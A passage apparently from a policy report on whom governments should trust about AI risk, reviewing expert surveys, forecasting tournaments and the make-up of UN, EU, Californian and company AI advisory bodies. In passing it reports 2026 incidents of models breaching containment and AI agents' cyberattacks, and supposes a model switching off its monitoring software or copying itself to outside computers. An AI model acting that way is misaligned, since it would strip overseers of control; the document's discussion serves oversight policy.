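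The UN panel had much less time. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes three months of work, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It presents the result as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts. The rush is understandable, but three months can be enough for an outside review. Shapiro's committee, which had a narrower subject, was appointed in May 2010 and published at the end of August, and it still sent its draft to 12 outside reviewers and two monitors.

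Reviewers might have caught some slips in the UN report. The disclaimer says that the members' agreement is broad "but not unilateral", where they presumably meant "unanimous". More seriously, a passage on mental health states that several AI-based assistants have the FDA's approval "and are used by over half of American psychologists". It cites a psychiatric association for the approvals and an FDA document for the psychologists, so somebody may have swapped the references. Any clinical psychologist would have asked which products these were. But as with Saltz's comment on the glaciers, a careful reader could see without special training that the sentence needs checking.

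The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel presented its members' differences as a "broad consensus" and never explained how it handles minority positions. Dignum served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from an opponent of the project. The complaint is mostly fair. The panel does list seven areas in which it can't draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. But a government can learn from that list only that the evidence is thin, not whether the 40 members are evenly divided over what the evidence suggests or one of them disagrees with the other 39.

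Agreement between the two reports is also weaker confirmation than it seems. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the Safety Report for some of its central claims, such as the dilemma of having to act before the evidence is in. If the Safety Report had made a mistake there, the UN panel might well have repeated it, as the IPCC repeated a magazine's arithmetic error.

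The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and the panel's mandate already allows it to consult outside experts informally. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested that an advisory council review the annual report and add dissenting footnotes, partly to win political support. These footnotes could show where governments disagree with the scientists, but a psychologist would still need to check any sentence about psychologists.

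## How far expertise in building AI extends to judging its risks

Bengio became known for building AI, and governments and journalists often treat people with this background as the natural authorities on its dangers. This is partly justified, because someone who has trained language models can tell when a frightening or reassuring claim about them is technically confused. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends on things most AI researchers have never studied, such as how hard it is to grow a virus or how quickly governments act on a warning.

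### Do AI researchers know the safety research?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) tested how well AI specialists know some basic AI safety ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who answered, about two thirds were academics and 16 percent worked in industry. Nine percent, or at most ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

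The respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas on a five-point scale.

| Idea | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
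| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract states that only 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

People who knew AI safety concepts such as scalable oversight and instrumental convergence tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Those who knew instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion.

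Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, which would produce the same correlation. A small experiment within the survey could have helped separate these explanations. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. Five minutes of reading is a weak test of what an education in the subject would do, but the result doesn't support Field's explanation.

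Vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Some 43 percent of respondents were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing a model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, though many of them presumably do this at work. And 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, though most barely knew that term.

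Still, 77 percent of Field's sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and many of those who agreed can't have read much about these risks. An advisory body that appoints a distinguished machine-learning researcher should therefore ask what she has read about safety. It should also ask safety specialists what they know about ordinary machine learning, since those in the sample knew somewhat less about it than the other respondents did.

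### What thousands of researchers answered

The largest surveys on this subject come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the group's 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and its 2023 survey, which had 2,778. For the 2023 survey, the researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. They asked how likely it was that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

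These surveys show that some people who work on AI take the danger seriously, which was easy to deny before. But the 5 percent figure is much better evidence of what researchers think than of how large the risk is, partly because their answers depended on how the questions were worded.

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three further questions, chosen at random. The first was about the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5 percent. The second was about the chance that people's inability to control AI will cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first, yet the median was 10 percent. The doubling exaggerates the difference between the groups because people favour round numbers.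 A chance of at least 10 percent was given by 47 percent of the first group and 51 percent of the second. The third question added a limit of 100 years to the first, and the median was also 5 percent.

Wording made a much larger difference to predictions about timing. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. A machine that can do all of a surgeon's tasks can presumably do a surgeon's job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Respondents also gave earlier dates when asked for the year in which a probability would reach 50 percent than when asked for the probabilities for particular years. They expected machines to match people at every task in 17 years on the first version and 34 years on the second.

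Events in their own field have also surprised AI researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. In AI Impacts' main series of surveys, the forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

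Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers suspected AI Impacts' survey of bias because the group had taken money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that often treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. They also objected to how the survey framed some questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that the invitations did not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered a first question finished the survey. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or something similar was also 5 percent, so people already worried about AI can't have produced the result.

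That answers the charge of bias well, but it weakens the case for deferring to the 5 percent estimate. Some respondents could not remember ever thinking about the subject, yet they gave the same estimate as respondents overall. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Perhaps 5 percent is what careful people say about a terrible outcome they can't rule out.

Grace and colleagues warn that their survey respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. They repeated the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

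### Specialists against trained forecasters

If experience in AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting, perhaps governments should ask superforecasters. These are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier competitions, mostly about events up to two years away. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute invited superforecasters and specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other dangers to a tournament. The 169 participants made forecasts, explained them and spent four months trying to persuade one another.

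Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent. AI specialists gave 3 percent, nuclear and biological specialists 2 percent, and specialists in extinction risks generally 4.75 percent. There were few AI specialists, so the margin of error around their figure is wide, from 0.49 to 10 percent.

The organisers paid for persuasive arguments, but neither side changed the other's mind much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon be embarrassed by being wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried the others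 were.

The format may partly explain why the experts changed their forecasts so little. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants describe waiting more than a week for replies and trying to make sense of hasty notes by people they didn't know. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts might have changed their forecasts more if they had discussed their models face to face, as in the earthquake workshops.

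By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
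| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists' forecasts of AI progress were clearly more accurate than the superforecasters', though both groups underestimated it. The specialists did worse on climate technology, where they expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists may have tended to expect rapid progress in any technology, which would explain both results. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant in either did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

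### Why the AI results say little about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who had made more accurate short-term forecasts did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. These results do not support the conclusion that specialists judge the risk of extinction more accurately.

The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they seem. They all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI systems, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. And predicting that an AI system will win a mathematics medal is only a small part of predicting extinction, which also requires judging whether such a system would turn against people, whether its developers would notice in time, and whether it could overcome everyone trying to stop it.

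Humanity's survival to 2100 would be almost no evidence that superforecasters had judged the risk from AI better than AI specialists. Superforecasters gave a 99.62 percent probability that AI would not cause human extinction by then, and AI specialists gave 97 percent. Survival is therefore only about 1.03 times as likely if the superforecasters are right as it is if the specialists are.

Progress in AI does have some bearing on the risk. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on a newer panel for the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a median of 2 percent if AI advances slowly up to 2030, and 10 percent if it advances rapidly. A superforecaster whose 2022 forecasts underestimated AI's abilities therefore has a reason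 to raise her estimate of the danger. She can't work out how much to raise it from the benchmark results, because they don't measure how often a very capable system causes a catastrophe.

Small probabilities are hard to elicit. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which the institute asked members of the public about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when they answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Specialists and superforecasters are more used to such numbers and probably less easily swayed, but even a much smaller effect could account for the gap between 0.38 and 3 percent.

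### The continuing panel

The newer panel began in 2025 and answers questions about AI every month. Its second round had 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and staff of policy institutes, along with 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public.

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. *Wave 2* (2025) reports their median probability estimates as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that maintain proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day, according to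 MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

Events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen, so this doesn't prove the experts wrong. Some also gave low figures because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and an award. But they erred in the same direction as in the earlier tournament. This time the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so no group did much better than the others.

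The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale for ranking technologies. Experts raised their average by 0.2 points and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters now expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80 percent reliability, by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters also thought smaller disasters were more likely. They gave a 70 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 percent. The view that superforecasters play AI down therefore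 relies on forecasts from 2022.

Readers of such figures have to check what the experts were asked. The institute's first report on the panel presented some answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate or rapid progress, but the experts had predicted how many panel members would later choose each description as the best match. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate can still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. According to titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and a comment on it, the institute corrected the report after critics pointed out the error.

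### Who becomes an expert on AI risk

People who look into AI risk and decide it is negligible usually work on something else. Those who become safety specialists are mostly people who found the danger convincing, often before they knew much about it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had entered the field for unrelated reasons. In Field's survey, safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. The survey can't show how much of this gap comes from what safety researchers learned and how much from why they joined the field.

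The tournament had the same difficulty. About 42 percent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the report quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Experts from outside that movement might have given different estimates.

In AI companies, selection probably works in the other direction, because a person who thinks building more powerful AI is reckless is less likely to take a job doing it and more likely to leave. Those who stay depend on the company for their salaries and may own shares in it, so they have a reason to believe its product is safe enough to sell.

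Company leaders have mixed incentives, because a firm that seems close to human-level AI attracts investors, while one that seems dangerous attracts regulators. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that industry leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel's experts, using a demanding definition, gave a median of 2050. But a forecast can be right even if the forecaster gains from it. In 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said his company was close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Some panel members dismissed this as corporate talk, while others took it as evidence and gave higher probabilities. The second group was closer to the truth, though a different company's model helped to solve a different problem.

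Superforecasters have no such stake, but they were also selected, mainly for their accuracy on short-range questions about politics and world affairs, where the best guess is often that little will change. The habit of expecting little change may have made their forecasts less accurate when AI improved suddenly.

### Four answers to the question of whom to trust

The best reason to defer to machine-learning researchers is that every scenario about dangerous AI includes claims about how AI systems work. These researchers can tell whether a scenario misdescribes how a developer trains a model or assumes an ability that no known method would produce. There are also thousands of them, with widely differing opinions, so a government that consults them broadly will hear from more than one school of thought. They deserve deference on these technical claims, but much less on the probability of a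 catastrophe, because their answers change with the wording of the question and many of them haven't studied it.

Safety specialists have studied the dangers of AI, and by Ballantyne's standard a machine-learning researcher who dismisses those dangers without reading their work is trespassing. People close to this community have also forecast AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040 and feared its consequences. Their median forecasts for tests of AI's research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same group underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI. The risk of a catastrophe depends on both the technology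 and society's response to it, and the group predicted the technology better.

An official who distrusts the motives of both groups might prefer forecasters with a track record. Of the three, only the forecasters were selected for measured accuracy. They are used to thinking about small probabilities, their careers don't depend on the answer, and they have shown they can change their minds. They are a good choice for questions that will be settled within a year or two, and for challenging a specialist's estimate. Their record is little help on extinction risk, because it comes from short-range questions about fairly ordinary events.

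The case for specialists in the harmed domain is that AI usually hurts people through something else, such as a virus, a failing power grid or a lost job. A labour economist, for example, has studied how jobs change when machines take over some of the tasks, and could have asked the AI researchers why they forecast a 69-year gap between automating every task and automating every job. Specialist knowledge also matters for judging AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, many panel members doubted that AI-discovered treatments would soon do much to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high, which a computer scientist could easily overlook.

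Domain specialists can be badly wrong about what AI will be able to do in their own subject. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The Riemann proof came 17 months later. A virologist could make the same mistake by testing this year's model and assuming that next year's will be no better. Knowledge of viruses or labour markets also doesn't help much in judging whether an AI system would deceive its developers.

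Each of these groups is most reliable on a different part of the question, so a board doesn't need to choose one group to answer all of it. For an AI-assisted pandemic, machine-learning researchers and forecasters could estimate what next year's models will be able to do, safety specialists could assess whether a model might be hiding some of its abilities, and a virologist could judge which obstacles would remain for a beginner. No group has a record of combining such answers well into one probability, which is one more reason to publish them separately.

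## How today's AI advisory bodies are staffed

If each group of experts is reliable on a different part of a question about AI risk, an advisory body needs members from several groups, or a quick way to consult experts from the groups it lacks. The bodies that governments and companies have set up since 2023 differ a good deal in who their members are.

| Body | Size | Who appoints the members | What they do |
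|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Write a yearly scientific assessment |
| EU scientific panel | 60 | The European Commission | Advise the office that enforces the EU's AI Act and warn it of dangers |
| California's advisers | 4 | The governor | Advise on one set of recommendations |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 4 in 2024 | OpenAI's board | Oversee safety and, if necessary, delay a release |
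| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5 at its launch | The existing trustees | Choose some of the company's directors |

The two company bodies are the closest thing either company has to a safety board, though they aren't strictly advisory, because their members make some decisions themselves.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 for each seat, according to the United Nations. The members' three-year terms began on 12 February 2026 (IISD, *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*).

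The selectors looked for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of men and women, with members from both developing and developed countries. They also took governments' nominations into account. No more than two members could have the same nationality. The selectors chose 19 women and 21 men.

These criteria don't name any subject the panel must cover. The US National Academies work out what expertise a committee needs from the question it will answer, but the UN panel's question is the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI outside military use, and almost any distinguished AI researcher knows something about that. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains that the panel's first report covered. They include the economy, security, the environment, human rights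 and child safety, so the panel has given itself a very hybrid question.

The panel's members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and won a Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The pairing makes sense for a panel that has to cover both how AI systems work and how they affect public debate.

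### What the members' biographies show

The UN publishes a two- or three-sentence biography for most members. The table counts what the entries in the UN's *Panel Members* mention.

| What the biography mentions | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Work on AI safety or alignment | 2 | Qinghua Lu, of Australia's national science agency; Maximilian Nickel, of Meta |
| A main field outside computing | At least 7 | A journalist (Ressa), a philosopher (Mark Coeckelbergh), two physicists (Melahat Bilge Demirköz and Román Orús), an expert on children's rights (Sonia Livingstone), a physician (Bilal Mateen) and an economist (Leslie Teo) |
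| A job at an American technology company | 4 | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Nickel (Meta) and Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) |
| A job at another company that develops AI | At least 2 | Andrei Neznamov (the Russian bank Sberbank) and Orús (Multiverse Computing, in Spain) |

The count of two for safety is too low. Bengio's entry lists him as the world's most cited computer scientist and co-president of LawZero, but omits the Safety Report and the fact that LawZero is a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. Yet when the panel's first report came out, he warned that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Three members besides Lu mention "responsible AI", a broader field that shares some questions with safety, and another works on robust machine learning.

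The other rows are also approximate. Few entries list what a member studied, so the second row counts present or former fields rather than degrees. The counts in the company rows would be higher if they included people who build AI outside large firms, such as Teo, who leads the development of a language model for Southeast Asia at a national programme, and Vukosi Marivate, who co-founded an African AI company. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a research laboratory.

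Safety specialists are a small minority even by a generous count, and some other fields seem to be missing. No member's biography mentions virology, biosecurity or law, and only one mentions cybersecurity. Yet the panel's first report discusses how much AI helps people make biological weapons. By Ballantyne's standard, a computer scientist who drafts that passage needs a colleague from virology or biosecurity. The panel may consult outside experts informally, but nothing requires it to.

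The lack of lawyers may have affected the report's definition of AI, since a lawyer on the drafting team would probably have asked whom the definition makes responsible. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares it with earlier definitions from the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He argues that the panel's version obscures the role of the people who design and develop AI systems, and that policies based on it will do the same. He attributes this to an attempt to sound neutral, not to the choice of members.

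Tucker and colleagues complain that the report gives too much space to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risks, and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. They add that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. This seems to contradict the seat count, but both can be true because some members have more influence than others. A co-chair with a worldwide reputation can shape a report more than several colleagues who rarely speak, so the seat count shows what knowledge is available but not whose views the report will reflect.

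### The UN panel's ties to companies and donors

Governments argued about the independence of the UN's AI panel before they created it. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, describes them in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but four of its members now have their main jobs at such companies.

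The negotiators couldn't agree on detailed rules, so the resolution that created the panel doesn't say how it should settle its procedures. In the climate panel, a plenary of all member states decides these, including the policy on conflicts of interest. Because UN agencies compete for money and responsibilities, governments preferred to draw on several agencies for the AI panel's secretariat rather than put the UN's digital technology office in charge. The digital office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other agencies, although the UN states that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work.

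The members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. In a speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep their advice impartial and trusted. But in July 2026 Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the report didn't declare the members' interests. It named the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that originated in technology wealth, but didn't give amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues said this wasn't evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted the panel to publish each member's interests and set up a standing committee that could make members withdraw from particular topics.

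The criticism became sharper in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. The headline was *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. The UN's acknowledgement is important, but "conflicts" could mean that a member stood to gain from a particular finding, or only that members had ties they needed to declare.

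A tie to a company's funder is also less direct than a tie to the company. Suppose a philanthropist owns shares in an AI developer and gives money to a panel member's institute. The member doesn't profit when the developer does well, but she may hesitate to annoy the philanthropist. Under the National Academies' rules, the grant wouldn't count as a conflict if the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the research, though a stricter body could reasonably count it.

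If the AI panel had published its declarations in March, readers could have judged the ties for themselves when the report came out. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the climate panel keeps its experts' declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. A database like the agency's would suit the AI panel better, because small groups of donors and companies pay for much of the research the panel assesses.

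### The European Union panel

The EU's panel has the narrower job of helping to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, especially its rules for general-purpose models. Its members advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that applies those rules, and can formally warn it about a dangerous model.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), experts may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This presumably rules out consulting for a provider but still lets experts pay for its chatbot. The secretariat must publish the experts' CVs and declarations of interest. Terms last two years, and the Commission can renew them.

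The regulation also sets quotas. If suitable people apply, each EU country gets at least one expert and at most three, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Citizens of these countries must fill at least four fifths of the seats. The Commission can depart from the national minimum if meeting it would leave important subjects uncovered. Applicants who qualify but don't get a seat go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members who leave.

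The European Commission appointed the full 60 experts in June 2026. The published list includes at least one expert from each of the 27 EU countries, and seven countries have the maximum of three. Eleven experts come from countries outside the quota area, one fewer than the rules allow.

According to the Commission, the panel's members have expertise in testing what models can do, methods for assessing risk, cyberattacks, companies' own security and the measurement of computing power. This list comes much closer than anything in the UN's criteria to naming the fields a task requires. Several members are well known in AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, and Adam Gleave co-founded the safety research group FAR.AI. Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu are doctors who have worked on biosecurity, and Michèle Finck is a law professor. The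 members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has long studied extinction risks at Cambridge, as chair. Bengio is a member too, so this panel isn't fully independent of the UN panel or the Safety Report either.

### How the EU panel investigates a model

The panel's sixty members are too many to draft an opinion together, so for each task the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. When choosing them, it consults the panel's chair and considers the candidates' expertise, availability and possible conflicts of interest. Members can also start work on a warning without a request from the Commission.

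Suppose a rapporteur suspects that a company's new model can switch off the software that monitors it, and needs the company's internal test results. The rapporteur first needs authorisation from 20 members, a third of the panel. The request must explain why the task is impossible without the results. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can require the company to hand over the information. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see it, for a limited time.

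If the documents confirm the suspicion, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". This takes a majority of all members, or 31 votes. At most three of those 31 people will have read the company's documents, so at least 28 must rely on what their colleagues tell them. The regulation doesn't specify how much the three may reveal.

There are good reasons for both restrictions. An alert can lead to measures against a company, so three people shouldn't be able to issue one alone, and a company will be more open if fewer outsiders read its secrets. But together the restrictions put most voters in the position of a cardiologist who has to follow the liver specialist's opinion. The Commission could reduce the problem by appointing contributors who are likely to disagree with the rapporteur. If all three then support an alert, the other members have more reason to trust them.

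The panel's first large test came within months, when the Commission called a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. The members also discussed whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The AI Office later sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their safety practices.

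These were the AI Office's own requests, so the panel apparently didn't need the 20-member procedure. Writing the questions is a good use of outside specialists. An official might ask only about attacks that caused damage, while a safety researcher would also want to hear about a model that escaped its test environment without causing harm. The panel's ability to judge the answers will depend on how many members get to read them.

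At their first in-person meeting, on 23 November, the members began planning work on loss of control, cyber risks, manipulation, model testing, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They can also suggest topics themselves, so specialists can point out dangers that the officials haven't thought of.

### California's four advisers

California needed advice much faster. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. According to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), the order required state agencies to speed up two new laws on independent auditors and bring in experts to recommend further changes. One was to widen the legal definition of a critical safety incident to cover a loss of control, such as a recent attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers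 share AI models.

Newsom named four advisers on 23 September:

- Jason Goldman managed products at Google and Twitter in their early years and later ran digital communications at the White House, where he was the first person to hold that job.
- Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI.
- Alondra Nelson is a social scientist who was acting director of the White House science office.
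- Rob Reich is a Stanford professor who studies the governance of new technology and advised the US AI Safety Institute.

None of them mainly builds or tests AI models. In *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), the Governor of California promised that they would also talk to leading technical researchers in AI safety.

The choice suits most of the question, because all four have experience relevant to law and institutional design. Those fields cover whether companies or the state should hire auditors, and who may order a shutdown. But whether a shutdown would work is a technical matter. For example, a model might have copied itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, and a computer security specialist would be better at judging how likely that is.

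The recommendations came out on 18 November, eight weeks after the appointments. They would let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. A legislator can understand the 48-hour deadline without technical help, but a limit on self-improvement is much harder to write. Engineers already use AI for some of their work, so somebody has to decide at what point people are no longer designing the new model.

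It isn't clear how far the advisers support each proposal. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) attributes the recommendations to the expert panel. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says a state agency developed the report and consulted the four experts and the state's emergency office. If the second account is right, the advisers' names lend authority to a text that officials wrote. The advisers' role would be clearer if each had added a sentence on what they would have changed.

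An earlier Californian group published its advice, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), under its members' own names, as scholars acting independently of their institutions. Its leaders included the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes as well as the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, so it had more technical expertise at the top. It also had most of a year to prepare its advice.

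By November 2026 Cuéllar was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and he welcomed the new report's attention to independent testing. His later job doesn't show that his earlier advice was biased. But rules that cover only current interests, as the National Academies' rules do, don't address the possibility that a member may later work for a company affected by the advice. A waiting period between the report and such a job would, though it might discourage people who expect to need work in the industry from serving.

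### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. That September the company announced that the committee would become independent of management, with four members who were all OpenAI directors. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who headed the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had studied ways to get around language models' safeguards. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

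OpenAI said that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until the leaders had dealt with its concerns. The four members covered machine learning, security and law, but none was a biologist or a social scientist. They would have had to depend on staff and consultants for the virus question.

Members of such a committee can learn about a model months before anyone on the UN or EU panels, but the people who brief them work for the company that wants to sell the model. Britain's BSE specialists were misinformed about slaughterhouses because they depended on officials in the same way. The committee would be safer from this problem if its members sometimes hired their own testers and gave them the model directly.

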